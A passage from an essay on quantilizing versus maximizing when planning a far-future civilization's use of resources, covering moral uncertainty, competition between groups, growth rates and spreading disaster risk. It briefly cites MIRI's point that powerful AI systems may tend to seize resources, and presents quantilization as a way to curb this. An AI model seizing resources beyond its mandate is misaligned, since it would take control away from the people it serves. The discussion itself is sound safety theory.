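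Each share also has the original problem, because even supporters of the right theory can measure value incorrectly. Suppose hedonism is true and its supporters maximize a measure of pleasure. If the plan that scores highest has a 65 percent chance of being a worthless fake, as in the earlier bell curve example, their half of the resources produces on average 17.5 percent of the attainable value. If they quantilize and keep 79 percent of the best plan's value, the average is 39.5 percent, ignoring the quantilizer's small chance of failure.

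So planners can combine the two safeguards. They can divide the resources to protect against a mistaken theory, and quantilize within each share to protect against a mistaken measure. Neither safeguard protects against a false belief that all the theories share. Dividing the resources can also be worse than following a single theory if one group's ideal outcome is terrible by another group's standards. If an experience that hedonists regard as bliss is actually agony, giving them half the galaxies guarantees vast suffering.

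### Can restraint survive competition?

Planners who quantilize may have to compete with others who maximize. According to MIRI, if powerful AI systems tend to seize resources but doing so is very unlikely under γ, a quantilizer will be less likely to do it. This is an advantage if nobody else is trying to seize them, but a rival willing to do so might end up with most of the galaxies.

Small differences in growth can add up. Suppose two civilizations begin with equal resources. One maximizes its growth and grows by 2 percent a year, while the other takes more care and grows by 1.9 percent. After 1,000 years, the first has 73 percent of their combined resources. Differences in speed could matter even more. By Armstrong and Sandberg's estimates, probes launched at 99 percent of the speed of light could reach about 36 times as many galaxies as probes launched at half the speed of light.

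A civilization can claim resources quickly and still be cautious about how it uses them. It could send fast ships to hold unclaimed galaxies and quantilize later among plans for using them. But the planners would then need a very aggressive expansion strategy, which could have hidden harms of its own. They might even be tempted to hand the expansion over to a maximizer, much as a satisficer might do to reach its threshold.

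Restraint is much easier to maintain if everyone's claims to resources are secure. Suppose ten groups each control a tenth of the galaxies, and one of them maximizes a faulty proxy. If its failure stays within its own borders, the other nine lose nothing by being careful. If quantilizing has the higher expected value for a group, that group has a reason to quantilize regardless of what the others do.

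If failures can spread, one reckless group can ruin the other nine. Suppose a maximizer has a 65 percent chance of causing a disaster that destroys everything, a quantilizer has a 1 in 10,000 chance, and the risks are independent. With ten maximizers, disaster is practically certain. If nine of the groups quantilize, the risk falls to about 65 percent, nearly all of it from the tenth. That is a real improvement, but persuading the tenth group to quantilize, or preventing it from acting, would reduce the risk far more.

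Bostrom notes that the larger the region we consider, the less certain we can be that no other civilization will settle much of it before we could get there. If one does, planners who don't know about it can't negotiate with it. Quantilizing a plan for the galaxies it settles would be pointless, and a longer trial at home would lose more than Ord's figures suggest.

Human groups could agree on limits before anyone leaves. Enforcing those limits afterwards would be much harder, because news that a settlement a billion light years away had broken the agreement would take a billion years to arrive.
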